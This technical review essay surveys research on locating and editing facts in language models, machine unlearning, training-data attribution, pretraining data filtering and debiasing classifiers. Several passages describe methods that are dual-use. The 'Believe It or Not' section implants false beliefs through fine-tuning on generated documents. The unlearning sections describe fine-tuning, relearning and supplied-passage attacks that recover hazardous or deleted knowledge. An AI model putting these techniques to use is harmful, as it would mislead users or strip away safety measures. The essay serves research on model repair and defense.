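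Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the layer-15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention heads later copy the result to the position where the model produces its answer.

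They tested this idea with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats one MLP weight matrix $W$ as a memory. The matrix receives a key, which is a vector that represents the subject, and returns a value, which represents what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the subject's key $k_*$ and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

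$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarizes the keys found in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix is one column times one row, hence "rank-one". Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Any other key $k$ receives a fraction of the same change:

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_* = (1, 0)$. A subject with the key $(0, 1)$ is unaffected, but one with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ receives 60% of the change. Editing a fact about one landmark can therefore affect another landmark with a similar key.

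Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact to measure both the edit and the spillover. Each record gives a false answer to replace a true one, along with rephrased prompts and prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not change. If we count the original answer as the fault, ROME's fix rate on rephrased prompts in GPT-2 XL was about 95%, compared with 84% for ordinary fine-tuning of one layer and 32% for fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights could move. On similar subjects, the model preferred the right answer 78.1% of the time before editing, 75.4% after ROME and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuning baselines were rather weak because they trained on a single statement of each new fact.

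ROME edits one fact at a time and only in one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" doesn't change what the model says when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME's successor, MEMIT, which spreads a batch of edits over several layers. They used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the prompts and 89.7% of the rephrased ones, and its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed. Fine-tuning reached 69.6% and 64.8%.

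Applying edits one after another does more damage to the model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that as edits to GPT-J accumulated, they increasingly damaged neighboring facts. A single ROME edit could suddenly disable the model, while the decline with MEMIT was more gradual.

### Comparing the location with the edit, fact by fact

The success of ROME and MEMIT seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found the right place to edit. Meng and colleagues had also tried ROME at different layers and tokens, and on average it worked best near the site that tracing had identified. But the best site could still vary a lot between facts. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, many had their largest effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. If the traced location matters for editing,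 these facts should be harder to change in the usual layers.

To test this, Hase and colleagues edited each fact separately at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers. Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers.

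They then used regression to see how much of the variance in ROME's rewrite score each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect for the particular fact raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing is more useful for other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. They tried five versions of the editing problem with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, constrained fine-tuning of one layer, and constrained fine-tuning of five layers. For each version, the table shows what the edit would do to the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" and the most that tracing added to the explained variance with any of the four methods.

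| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer the model gave under noise | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely although the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

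Fact forcing has little practical use. Hase and colleagues designed it to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, and even on this task the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing results. For fact erasure, which is closer to a real repair, tracing added almost nothing.

One weakness of the main result is that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The scores on rephrased prompts are fairly good evidence that this lack of variation doesn't account for the result. On those prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's error injection scores, so tracing could have explained much more, but it added just 2.4 percentage points. Hase and colleagues found similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, with a tracing method that sets activations to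 zero, and with the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

### Why a true location can be a poor guide

Causal tracing may correctly identify where GPT-J carries a fact and still be a poor guide to where to edit it. Each layer of the model adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input. Suppose that the final score for "Seattle" exceeds the score for "Paris" by 4, and that layer 17 contributes all of that difference. If an edit makes layer 6 contribute −8, the difference becomes −4 and the model answers "Paris", even though layer 6 contributed nothing before the edit and layer 17 still contributes 4.

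The effects of real layers don't simply add up, since each layer's output also depends on the outputs of earlier layers. But Hase and colleagues suggest that something similar explains their results: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because arbitrarily swapping layers does great damage to a model, for which they cite a 2021 study of layer order. Meng and colleagues had cited the same study as evidence that layers are largely interchangeable, and had guessed that any middle MLP could hold any fact. If that guess is right, tracing a fact to a particular layer would not help much with editing it.

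The result also weakens a common way of validating explanations. Researchers often edit a component they have identified and treat the change in behavior as evidence that they identified the right one. If the same edit works almost anywhere, its success at one location is weak evidence that the model stored the fact there. Tracing did help more broadly by directing researchers to the MLPs and to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

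In the example with layers 6 and 17, the edit makes the model output "Paris", but the model still contains "Seattle". An edit can get a rewrite score of 100% whether it removed the old fact or only outweighed it.

### Finding the layers that look a fact up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that this difference matters and that a different kind of localization can address it. They call causal tracing and attribution patching "output tracing" because both score a component by its effect on the final output. These methods can give high scores to late components that turn a recalled fact into an answer. Editing those components may stop the model from using the fact to answer one kind of question while leaving it available for others.

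Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLPs that add the fact to the model's representation of the subject. They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For one dataset, of 1,567 athletes across three sports, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. Probe accuracy rose sharply from layer 2 to layer 7 in Gemma-7B and from layer 2 to layer 8 in the other two models, so they took those layers to be where the model looks up the sport.

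CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so they instead used path patching, which changes the signal between two chosen components and leaves the other paths alone. They first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, then the MLPs that supply those components with information.

They fine-tuned only the chosen components, with losses for giving the new answers, keeping the old answers to all other facts, and predicting ordinary text. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen by output tracing, randomly chosen components, all the MLPs, and the whole model. Nearly all of these edits did well on prompts in the training format, so the useful comparisons come from other tests.

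When the edits gave 16 or 64 athletes a new sport, those made to the lookup layers were more than 40 percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice questions than the others. The differences were much smaller when the edits reassigned every player of one sport to golf. On CounterFact, the lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions and had slightly fewer side effects on similar facts.

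A separate experiment tested whether the models could unlearn which athletes play basketball, with lower multiple-choice accuracy indicating better unlearning. Accuracy was 84.9% after training the components identified by causal tracing, 11.0% after training the lookup layers, and 19.6% after training the whole model. The lookup edit thus had a large advantage over causal tracing but a modest one over using no localization. It also scored slightly higher than whole-model training on a test of general knowledge, 61.3% to 59.5%.

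The relearning test has a similar limitation. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten facts returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. However, according to their appendix, training the whole model, all the MLPs or random components was competitive with the lookup edit. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the facts returned after any method, so the test couldn't separate the methods. The experiment is good evidence that output tracing can choose harmful places to edit, but weaker evidence that a lasting edit has to target the lookup layers.

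Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for the lookup edit, causal tracing and whole-model training, but reused one of these rates for the other baselines. Some of those baselines might have performed better with their own tuned rates.

Finding the lookup layers also took a lot of manual work. Guo and colleagues built on earlier research that had reverse-engineered how models recall facts, including athletes' sports. They repeated the analysis for new models, used a different procedure for each dataset, and had to set thresholds and decide what to leave out. For example, they edited only MLPs, although they also found attention heads that might contribute to the lookup. They could use probes for the athletes because there were only three sports. A developer with a new kind of fault would have no such earlier research to build on, whereas fine-tuning the whole model doesn't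 require this analysis.

Guo and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. In both studies, causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. Hase and colleagues did not test a lookup analysis, and they focused more on whether the model gave the new answer than on whether the old fact survived.

### Edits on newer models

Both studies used models that are now old and small, and later work mostly supports the doubts about causal tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt changes where tracing locates a fact. Tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16 for one wording, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third, but ROME has to edit the same layer for every wording.

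Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words over several steps, unlike ordinary language models, which write from left to right. In both kinds of model, tracing identified the same general region, the early and middle MLPs at the end of the subject's name, and edits there worked well. But the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits on them.

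They also found that a good location was not enough to make an edit work. Edits to the masked models often failed when the new answer was several tokens long, because the method had optimized the edit only for a fully masked answer. During generation, the answer is also partly filled in at some steps. Including those intermediate states in the optimization fixed much of the problem without changing the edit's location.

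Tracing seems to have helped a little in models that handle images or sound. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the layers of Gemma 3 chosen by tracing scored less than half a point higher than editing its last three layers on three standard measures. It scored about 4 points higher on a finer test of generalization but more than 2 points lower on a finer test of side effects. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest counterevidence, since edits were better and more specific at layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects. Meng and colleagues had also found that tracing and editing results agree on average, but average agreement doesn't show that tracing can choose the best layer for a particular fact.

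Some researchers now skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgments, ran ROME at a software library's default layer. This is reasonable if a layer that works on average is nearly as good as one chosen for each fact, as Hase and colleagues found.

### Tracing a wrong fact to documents

Similarly, finding the training documents that state a wrong fact may not identify the ones the model learned it from. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) made identifying those source documents a benchmark task called fact tracing. On real facts, every attribution method it tested did worse than BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The attribution methods were more competitive on synthetic data, especially when documents stated the same fact in different words.

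Keyword search can retrieve the wrong text. In an example from *FASTTRACK* (2024), a search for the claim that a company's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month returned one top result that contradicted the claim and another that was unrelated. Paraphrasing the queries also made BM25, a keyword search method, much less accurate.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the entire pretraining corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model, about 365 million passages, for text related to particular facts. BM25 placed a passage supporting the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar, their gradient-based method. They then trained the finished model for one step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. TrackStar's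 passages raised it by 2.11 percentage points on average and BM25's by 0.83. Many of TrackStar's passages encouraged a related guess without stating the fact, for example by linking a name to a nationality.

That experiment added passages, whereas a repair would remove them. Yu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a retraining test on 50 facts. Removing every document labeled as a source of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the documents BM25 selected, which included 76% of the labeled ones, lowered it by 15 points, and removing those selected by TRAK, EK-FAC or a plain comparison of gradients lowered it by even more. Some of the influential documents taught the model how to answer a type of question. Deleting them may weaken a false claim more than deleting the documents that state it, but it could also hurt true answers to the same type of question.

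Deleting training examples is more likely to work when a few of them plainly state the error. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes a test with planted errors, such as examples that place the origin of an Italian cheese in Canada. Retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject reduced false answers more when attribution methods ranked the examples than when simpler baselines did.

Errors in a pretrained model often have no such source. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 questions that their model answered wrongly and found a supporting passage for only 28.5% of the answers. Many of these answers were not really wrong. For instance, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key had "comedian". TrackStar misses many supporting passages, so some of the other errors may have sources it didn't find, but Chang and colleagues think the model was often guessing from partial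 information. Deleting documents is a poor remedy for a guess because the model lacks the right information.

A developer can supply that information by adding documents, which requires no attribution. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with AlphaEdit, a more recent mechanistic editing method, on Llama 3.3 70B. They tried to implant 24 false facts, for example that people normally bake cakes at 450°F. For each fact, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated documents consistent with it, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

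The fine-tuned models used most of the new facts in indirectly related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually defended them when another model argued against them. AlphaEdit often implanted one consequence of a fact but failed to produce a coherent belief. A system prompt asserting the fact worked well in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Fine-tuning on documents was least reliable for blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity.

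The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit, because it takes short statements about one subject and Slocum and colleagues had to break detailed stories into such statements. They also did not test the correction of real errors. Still, document training left the model able to use a new fact, which a high rewrite score does not guarantee. But document training takes far more work, with 80,000 documents for a single fact, while MEMIT can write 10,000 facts into a model in one batch.

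## Unlearning: targeting weights or leaving out data

Sometimes a developer wants a model to lose information rather than learn a corrected version of it. Someone may have asked the company to delete their personal details, or the information may help people cause serious harm. The developer can try to remove the information from a model that has already learned it, which is called machine unlearning, or keep it out of the training data.

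### The retraining standard

Researchers usually judge unlearning by comparing the result with a model trained without the unwanted data. Let $S$ be the training set, $S_F$ the forget set (the examples to remove) and $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call an unlearning method $\mathcal{U}$ exact if

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(S), S_F) \overset{d}{=} \mathcal{A}(S \setminus S_F)$$

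The $d$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Because training is partly random, exact unlearning must produce each possible model as often as retraining would. A looser definition allows small differences. For every set of models $\mathcal{O}$, it requires

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(S), S_F) \in \mathcal{O}] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(S \setminus S_F) \in \mathcal{O}] + \delta$$

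and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. If $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, an outcome that retraining produces 10% of the time must occur between about 9% and 11% of the time after unlearning.

A model that has stopped giving an answer may still behave differently from one retrained without the data. Suppose an image classifier has to forget one photograph of a cat. A classifier retrained without that photograph would probably still recognize the cat, because it has seen many others, but with less confidence. If unlearning makes the classifier call the cat a truck, it has gone too far. Many methods use gradient ascent to raise the loss on the examples to be forgotten (the forget set), but Georgiev and colleagues point out that nobody knows how high the loss should go. The right level also differs between examples. They call this the missing targets problem.

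The information can also stay in the weights. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located "concept vectors", parts of the weights that encode particular concepts, in two open language models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model ran. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. This suggests that finding where a model stores information could make unlearning more thorough.

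The retraining standard concerns the removal of examples, but a developer may want to remove the knowledge itself. If other documents contain the same fact, a model retrained without the forget set will still learn it, so even exact unlearning would not remove it.

### Does it help to find the right weights?

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested localization on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictional authors. They tried to make two language models forget 10% of the pairs and remember the rest. Three localization methods each chose 10% of the models' value vectors (the rows of an MLP's second weight matrix), and unlearning changed only those. For comparison, the researchers also tried changing a random 10% of the vectors.

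The random choice worked better in both models. The scores measure the trade-off between forgetting and retention throughout unlearning, and higher is better. In OLMo 2 7B, random vectors scored 0.582, while localized ones scored between 0.508 and 0.542. In Llama 3.1 8B, random vectors were only slightly ahead, at 0.529 against 0.525 for the best localization method. None of the three methods was designed to find the fact-lookup layers, which Guo and colleagues found to be a better target than causally traced components.

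The localization methods might simply have chosen the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right ones:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the pairs to be retained. This model also served as the retraining standard.
2. They trained it on the forget set, but let training change only a random 10% of the value vectors.
3. They made it unlearn the forget set by changing either those same vectors or a different random 10%.

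Changing the right vectors gave no significant advantage with any of four unlearning methods in either model (every p-value was above 0.3). For one method in Llama, the score was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones. Changing the wrong vectors could even make each MLP's outputs resemble those of the model that had never seen the forget set. Changes in one place can evidently compensate for information stored in another, as Hase and colleagues suggested for fact editing. But a model that compensates for stored information might recover it more easily, and the scores measured only forgetting and retention.

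### LACUNA: storing information in known weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues also tested recovery in *LACUNA* (July 2026). They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models memorized too little to be useful.

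Three groups supplied the people to forget and three the people to remember. Boglioni and colleagues kept only details that the models could recite, and tested four types: email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers. They compared three existing methods:

- AlphaEdit, the editing method descended from ROME and MEMIT, changes a few layers that earlier work had identified.
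- MemFlex uses gradients to choose modules where the information to forget and the information to keep differ most.
- SimNPO trains the model against the unwanted answers and does no localization.

OracleGrad changes only the weights known to hold the unwanted details. It raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retained set.

To measure precision, they scored each weight by how much, or in what direction, unlearning changed it. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight outside them, so 0.5 is chance. They tried several scoring rules and reported each method's best result. The table shows the results for email addresses. The forgotten and retained columns give the percentage of tokens in the right answer that the model still predicted, and MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge.

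| Method | Model | Precision | Forgotten details (lower is better) | Retained details (higher is better) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1B | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 7B | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 1B | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| MemFlex | 7B | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 1B | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| SimNPO | 7B | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
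| OracleGrad | 1B | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |
| OracleGrad | 7B | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

OracleGrad had the best overall results for email addresses, although MemFlex nearly matched it in the larger model. For phone numbers, SimNPO removed more than OracleGrad in both models, leaving 1.7% compared with 6.3% in the smaller one and 1.1% compared with 11.0% in the larger. But SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail.

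Boglioni and colleagues then briefly trained the unlearned models on the details of other people and asked about each forgotten person 200 times. The models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked the email addresses of many of the 100 people. SimNPO leaked fewer, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest. For phone and license numbers, however, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad did, even though its precision was near chance. Changing the right weights may therefore make unlearning more durable, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

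The experiment also does not show whether OracleGrad was more durable because of its training objective or because of the weights it changes, since it differs from the other methods in both. Boglioni and colleagues did not run the same objective on an equal number of random weights. Lee and colleagues made that kind of comparison but did not test recovery. An experiment that did both would show which explanation is right.

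The near-chance precision of AlphaEdit and MemFlex results partly from LACUNA's design. Each group's weights are scattered randomly across the network, so about 15% of the eligible weights in any module belong to the forget groups. A method that selects whole layers or modules can't separate these weights from the others there. Ordinary training may not scatter information this way, and Boglioni and colleagues concede that it may not localize information much at all. For sensitive data, they suggest confining memorization to chosen weights during training, so nobody has to search for it later.

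*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) reports better results for localization. Its method uses gradients to find "critical neurons" for the forget set, then changes only those neurons and the attention layers. On TOFU, Llama 2 7B then had 78.0% exact matches on retained questions, compared with 72.3% for the same unlearning method without the restriction. But the restricted method also forgot less, with a fix rate of 77% compared with 88%. In OLMo 1B, it forgot more and retained slightly less.

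A second benchmark gave clearer support. Both versions reduced Llama's knowledge score on the forget set to zero, but the restricted version kept a score of 0.71 on the retained set, compared with 0.62 for the unrestricted version and 0.77 before unlearning. Agarwal and colleagues did not test randomly chosen neurons for comparison, so the gain may come from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

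### Turning off sparse autoencoder features

The features of a sparse autoencoder are a different target, since they may correspond to topics or people. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tried to suppress what four small models knew about individual TOFU authors. They scored each feature by its average activation on the target author minus its average activation on the other authors. While the model ran, they turned down between 50 and 500 of the highest-scoring features, reducing the top feature to about 2% of its activation and lower-scoring features by less.

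Their measure of success is selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{rise in loss on the forget set}}{\text{rise in loss on the retained set}}$$

(They add a tiny constant to the top and bottom to avoid dividing by zero.) In Llama 3.2 1B, increasing the SAE from about 4,000 features to 64,000 raised selectivity from 3.1 to 6.1. In GPT-2 Large it rose from 1.1, which is almost indiscriminate, to 5.5. In GPT-2 Small it fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.0. In the larger models, larger SAEs generally separated the two sets of authors better because fewer features were active on both sets. No layer was consistently the best place to intervene.

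Selectivity doesn't measure how much the model forgets. A ratio of 6 could mean that the two losses rose by 0.6 and 0.1, or by 0.06 and 0.01. The results therefore can't give a fix rate or a percentage of ability retained. Hatua and colleagues warn that their method is not certified deletion, because it leaves the weights unchanged and works only while the SAE is attached.

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARIA, which trains a simple classifier to detect a forbidden topic from the SAE features that activate as the model writes. When the classifier detects the topic, ARIA replaces the answer with "I don't know." On a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, ARIA lowered accuracy much more than four weight-changing methods did, and it kept the MMLU score within 1% of the original model's. Three attacks designed to recover the knowledge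 changed the amount of forgetting by less than 1%.

ARIA's errors are easy to interpret because information can leak only when the classifier misses the topic, and useful answers suffer only when it detects the topic wrongly. If it misses 2% of the relevant cases, the average leak is at most 2% of the worst possible one. But ARIA only restricts access and doesn't remove any of the model's knowledge, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the classifier. All four competing methods change the weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether SAE features work better for this purpose than an ordinary text classifier.

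### Leaving a topic out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about a hazardous area of biology from the training data, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used no training-data attribution. Their filter flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms. The strong version removes every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a shorter final stage. A weaker version sends the flagged documents from the final stage to a text classifier, which keeps about half of them.

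On a test set that included ordinary web text, the filter's list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove many irrelevant documents so that they would miss as few relevant ones as possible. They repeated a little of the remaining data so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

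They tested the models with multiple-choice questions, after removing those that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model scores each possible answer separately and can't compare them. Random guessing would score 25% in both formats.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous topic, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
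| Hazardous topic, separate answers | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the answers right by chance, so an ordinary fix rate would understate these results. The strong filter removed 42% of the accuracy above chance in the multiple-choice format and all of it in the harder format. Some of the remaining multiple-choice accuracy may come from skill at guessing.

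The filtered models were also hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the topic. The models withstood this more than ten times as long as those protected by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the topic.

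That resistance has limits. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run many thousands, although collecting suitable text may be expensive. The filtered models could also answer questions about the topic when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking blocked these answers, and combining it with the filter gave the broadest protection. No combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

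O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the topic to the training data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The documents may have made the models better at guessing, or may have been too inconsistent to teach a coherent false belief.

Filtering the data before pretraining added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. But to repair a finished model this way, a developer would have to pretrain it again, and pretraining took about five days on 128 high-end GPUs for each of these fairly small models.

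Filtering may also work only for some faults. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without special knowledge.

### Using datamodels to imitate retraining

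Georgiev and colleagues use training-data attribution to avoid the cost of retraining. Their method, datamodel matching, predicts what a retrained model would output and then fine-tunes the existing model to match. For an input $x$, the prediction is

$$h(x) = f_x(\theta) - \sum_{i \in S_F} \beta_i(x)$$

where $f_x(\theta)$ is the current output and $\beta_i(x)$ is the datamodel's estimate of how much example $i$ contributed to it. Suppose a classifier favors the right answer for a photograph by 5 points, and the three examples to forget contributed 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3. The target is then 5 − 2 = 3. Fine-tuning moves the output toward 3 and stops there, which solves the missing targets problem as long as the datamodel is accurate. The fine-tuning data consist of the forget set and a small sample of the retained examples.

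Tests of datamodel matching on two image-classification tasks compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. The method came close to full retraining and clearly beat earlier methods, which often did worse than leaving the model unchanged. It did not noticeably reduce accuracy, though outputs on some retained images still differed from those of retrained models.

When the targets were the outputs of real retrained models, fine-tuning took less than 5% of the computation for full retraining. Targets predicted by datamodels worked nearly as well, but the 5% leaves out the computation for the datamodels, which Georgiev and colleagues fitted to between 1,000 and 40,000 training runs. Even if 1,000 runs were enough and each took as much computation as full retraining, a developer would need more than 1,000 deletion requests to save any computation. TRAK reduced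 the computation for attribution by a factor of 1,000 and still beat the earlier methods, but the unlearning was less accurate.

The developer already knows which examples to forget, so attribution instead supplies the target for each output. Effects between examples also matter, because predictions that used only each image's effect on itself were much worse when the forget set consisted of related images. Georgiev and colleagues did not extend the method to language models, which would need far more computation because they have many possible outputs. They also compared only outputs, so the original information might still be recoverable from the weights.

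### Weights and data compared

A filtered model automatically meets the retraining standard for the documents the filter removed, but the filter may have missed other relevant documents. Datamodel matching came close to the standard on image classifiers. LACUNA's oracle removed nearly all of the email addresses, but it was given their locations. The methods can't be ranked by how well they make a model forget, because the experiments targeted material as different as a broad scientific topic, sets of images and the details of invented people.

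The evidence on durability favors leaving out the data, but the attacks used to test it differed greatly. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on hundreds of millions of tokens about the forbidden topic itself. Boglioni and colleagues adjusted only the last two layers, using a small set of other people's details. The closest to a direct comparison is between filtering and circuit breaking. Circuit breaking caused slightly more forgetting on ordinary multiple-choice questions but was much easier to undo. But it changes preset layers without first locating the knowledge in the model, so its weakness is not evidence against localization.

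Side effects varied as much within each approach as between the two. SimNPO seriously damaged the larger LACUNA model, while OracleGrad hardly harmed it. Filtering had little effect on general ability but removed many harmless biology documents. Cost depends mainly on when the developer discovers the problem. Before pretraining, a topic filter is cheap and needs no attribution. Afterward, changing the weights or adding a detector is usually the only affordable option, and choosing weights at random may work as well as current localization methods.

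## Debiasing classifiers: removing features or removing examples

A biased classifier has often learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Suppose a company trains a model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, and most of the professors in the training data are men while most of the nurses are women. The model can score well using only the words "he" and "she", but it will then mistake many female professors for nurses.

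Researchers often study this problem with Bias in Bios, a collection of more than 250,000 biographies from the internet, labeled with each person's profession and gender. Some have tried to fix the bias by removing features from the trained model, and others by removing examples from the training data.

### SHIFT: removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested the classifier on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

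The classifier named the right profession 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender ("professor" for a man, "nurse" for a woman) 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it was right for about 99% of people who fit the pattern in the training data and about 25% of people who didn't.

Their repair, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Estimate the indirect effect of every SAE feature on the classifier's accuracy, and keep the features with the largest effects. For this classifier, that gave a circuit of 67 features.
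2. Have a person judge whether each feature is relevant to the task, by looking at the text that activates it most and the words whose probability it changes. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If accuracy has suffered, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data with those features still off.

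The table shows the results on the balanced set. In the gender column, 50% means that the answers don't depend on gender.

| Classifier | Right profession | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
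| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle (trained on the balanced set) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining has a fix rate of 85% if we count errors on the worst group as the fault. Ablating 55 random features left worst-group accuracy at 24.4%, so the choice of features mattered.

Marks and colleagues also tried ablating neurons instead of SAE features. They could interpret almost none of the neurons, so they used the balanced labels to find the 55 with the most influence on gender. Ablating these helped much less than ablating SAE features, because the same neurons were also useful for recognizing professions. When a person chose which SAE features to ablate, worst-group accuracy was better than when the choice was based on the balanced labels.

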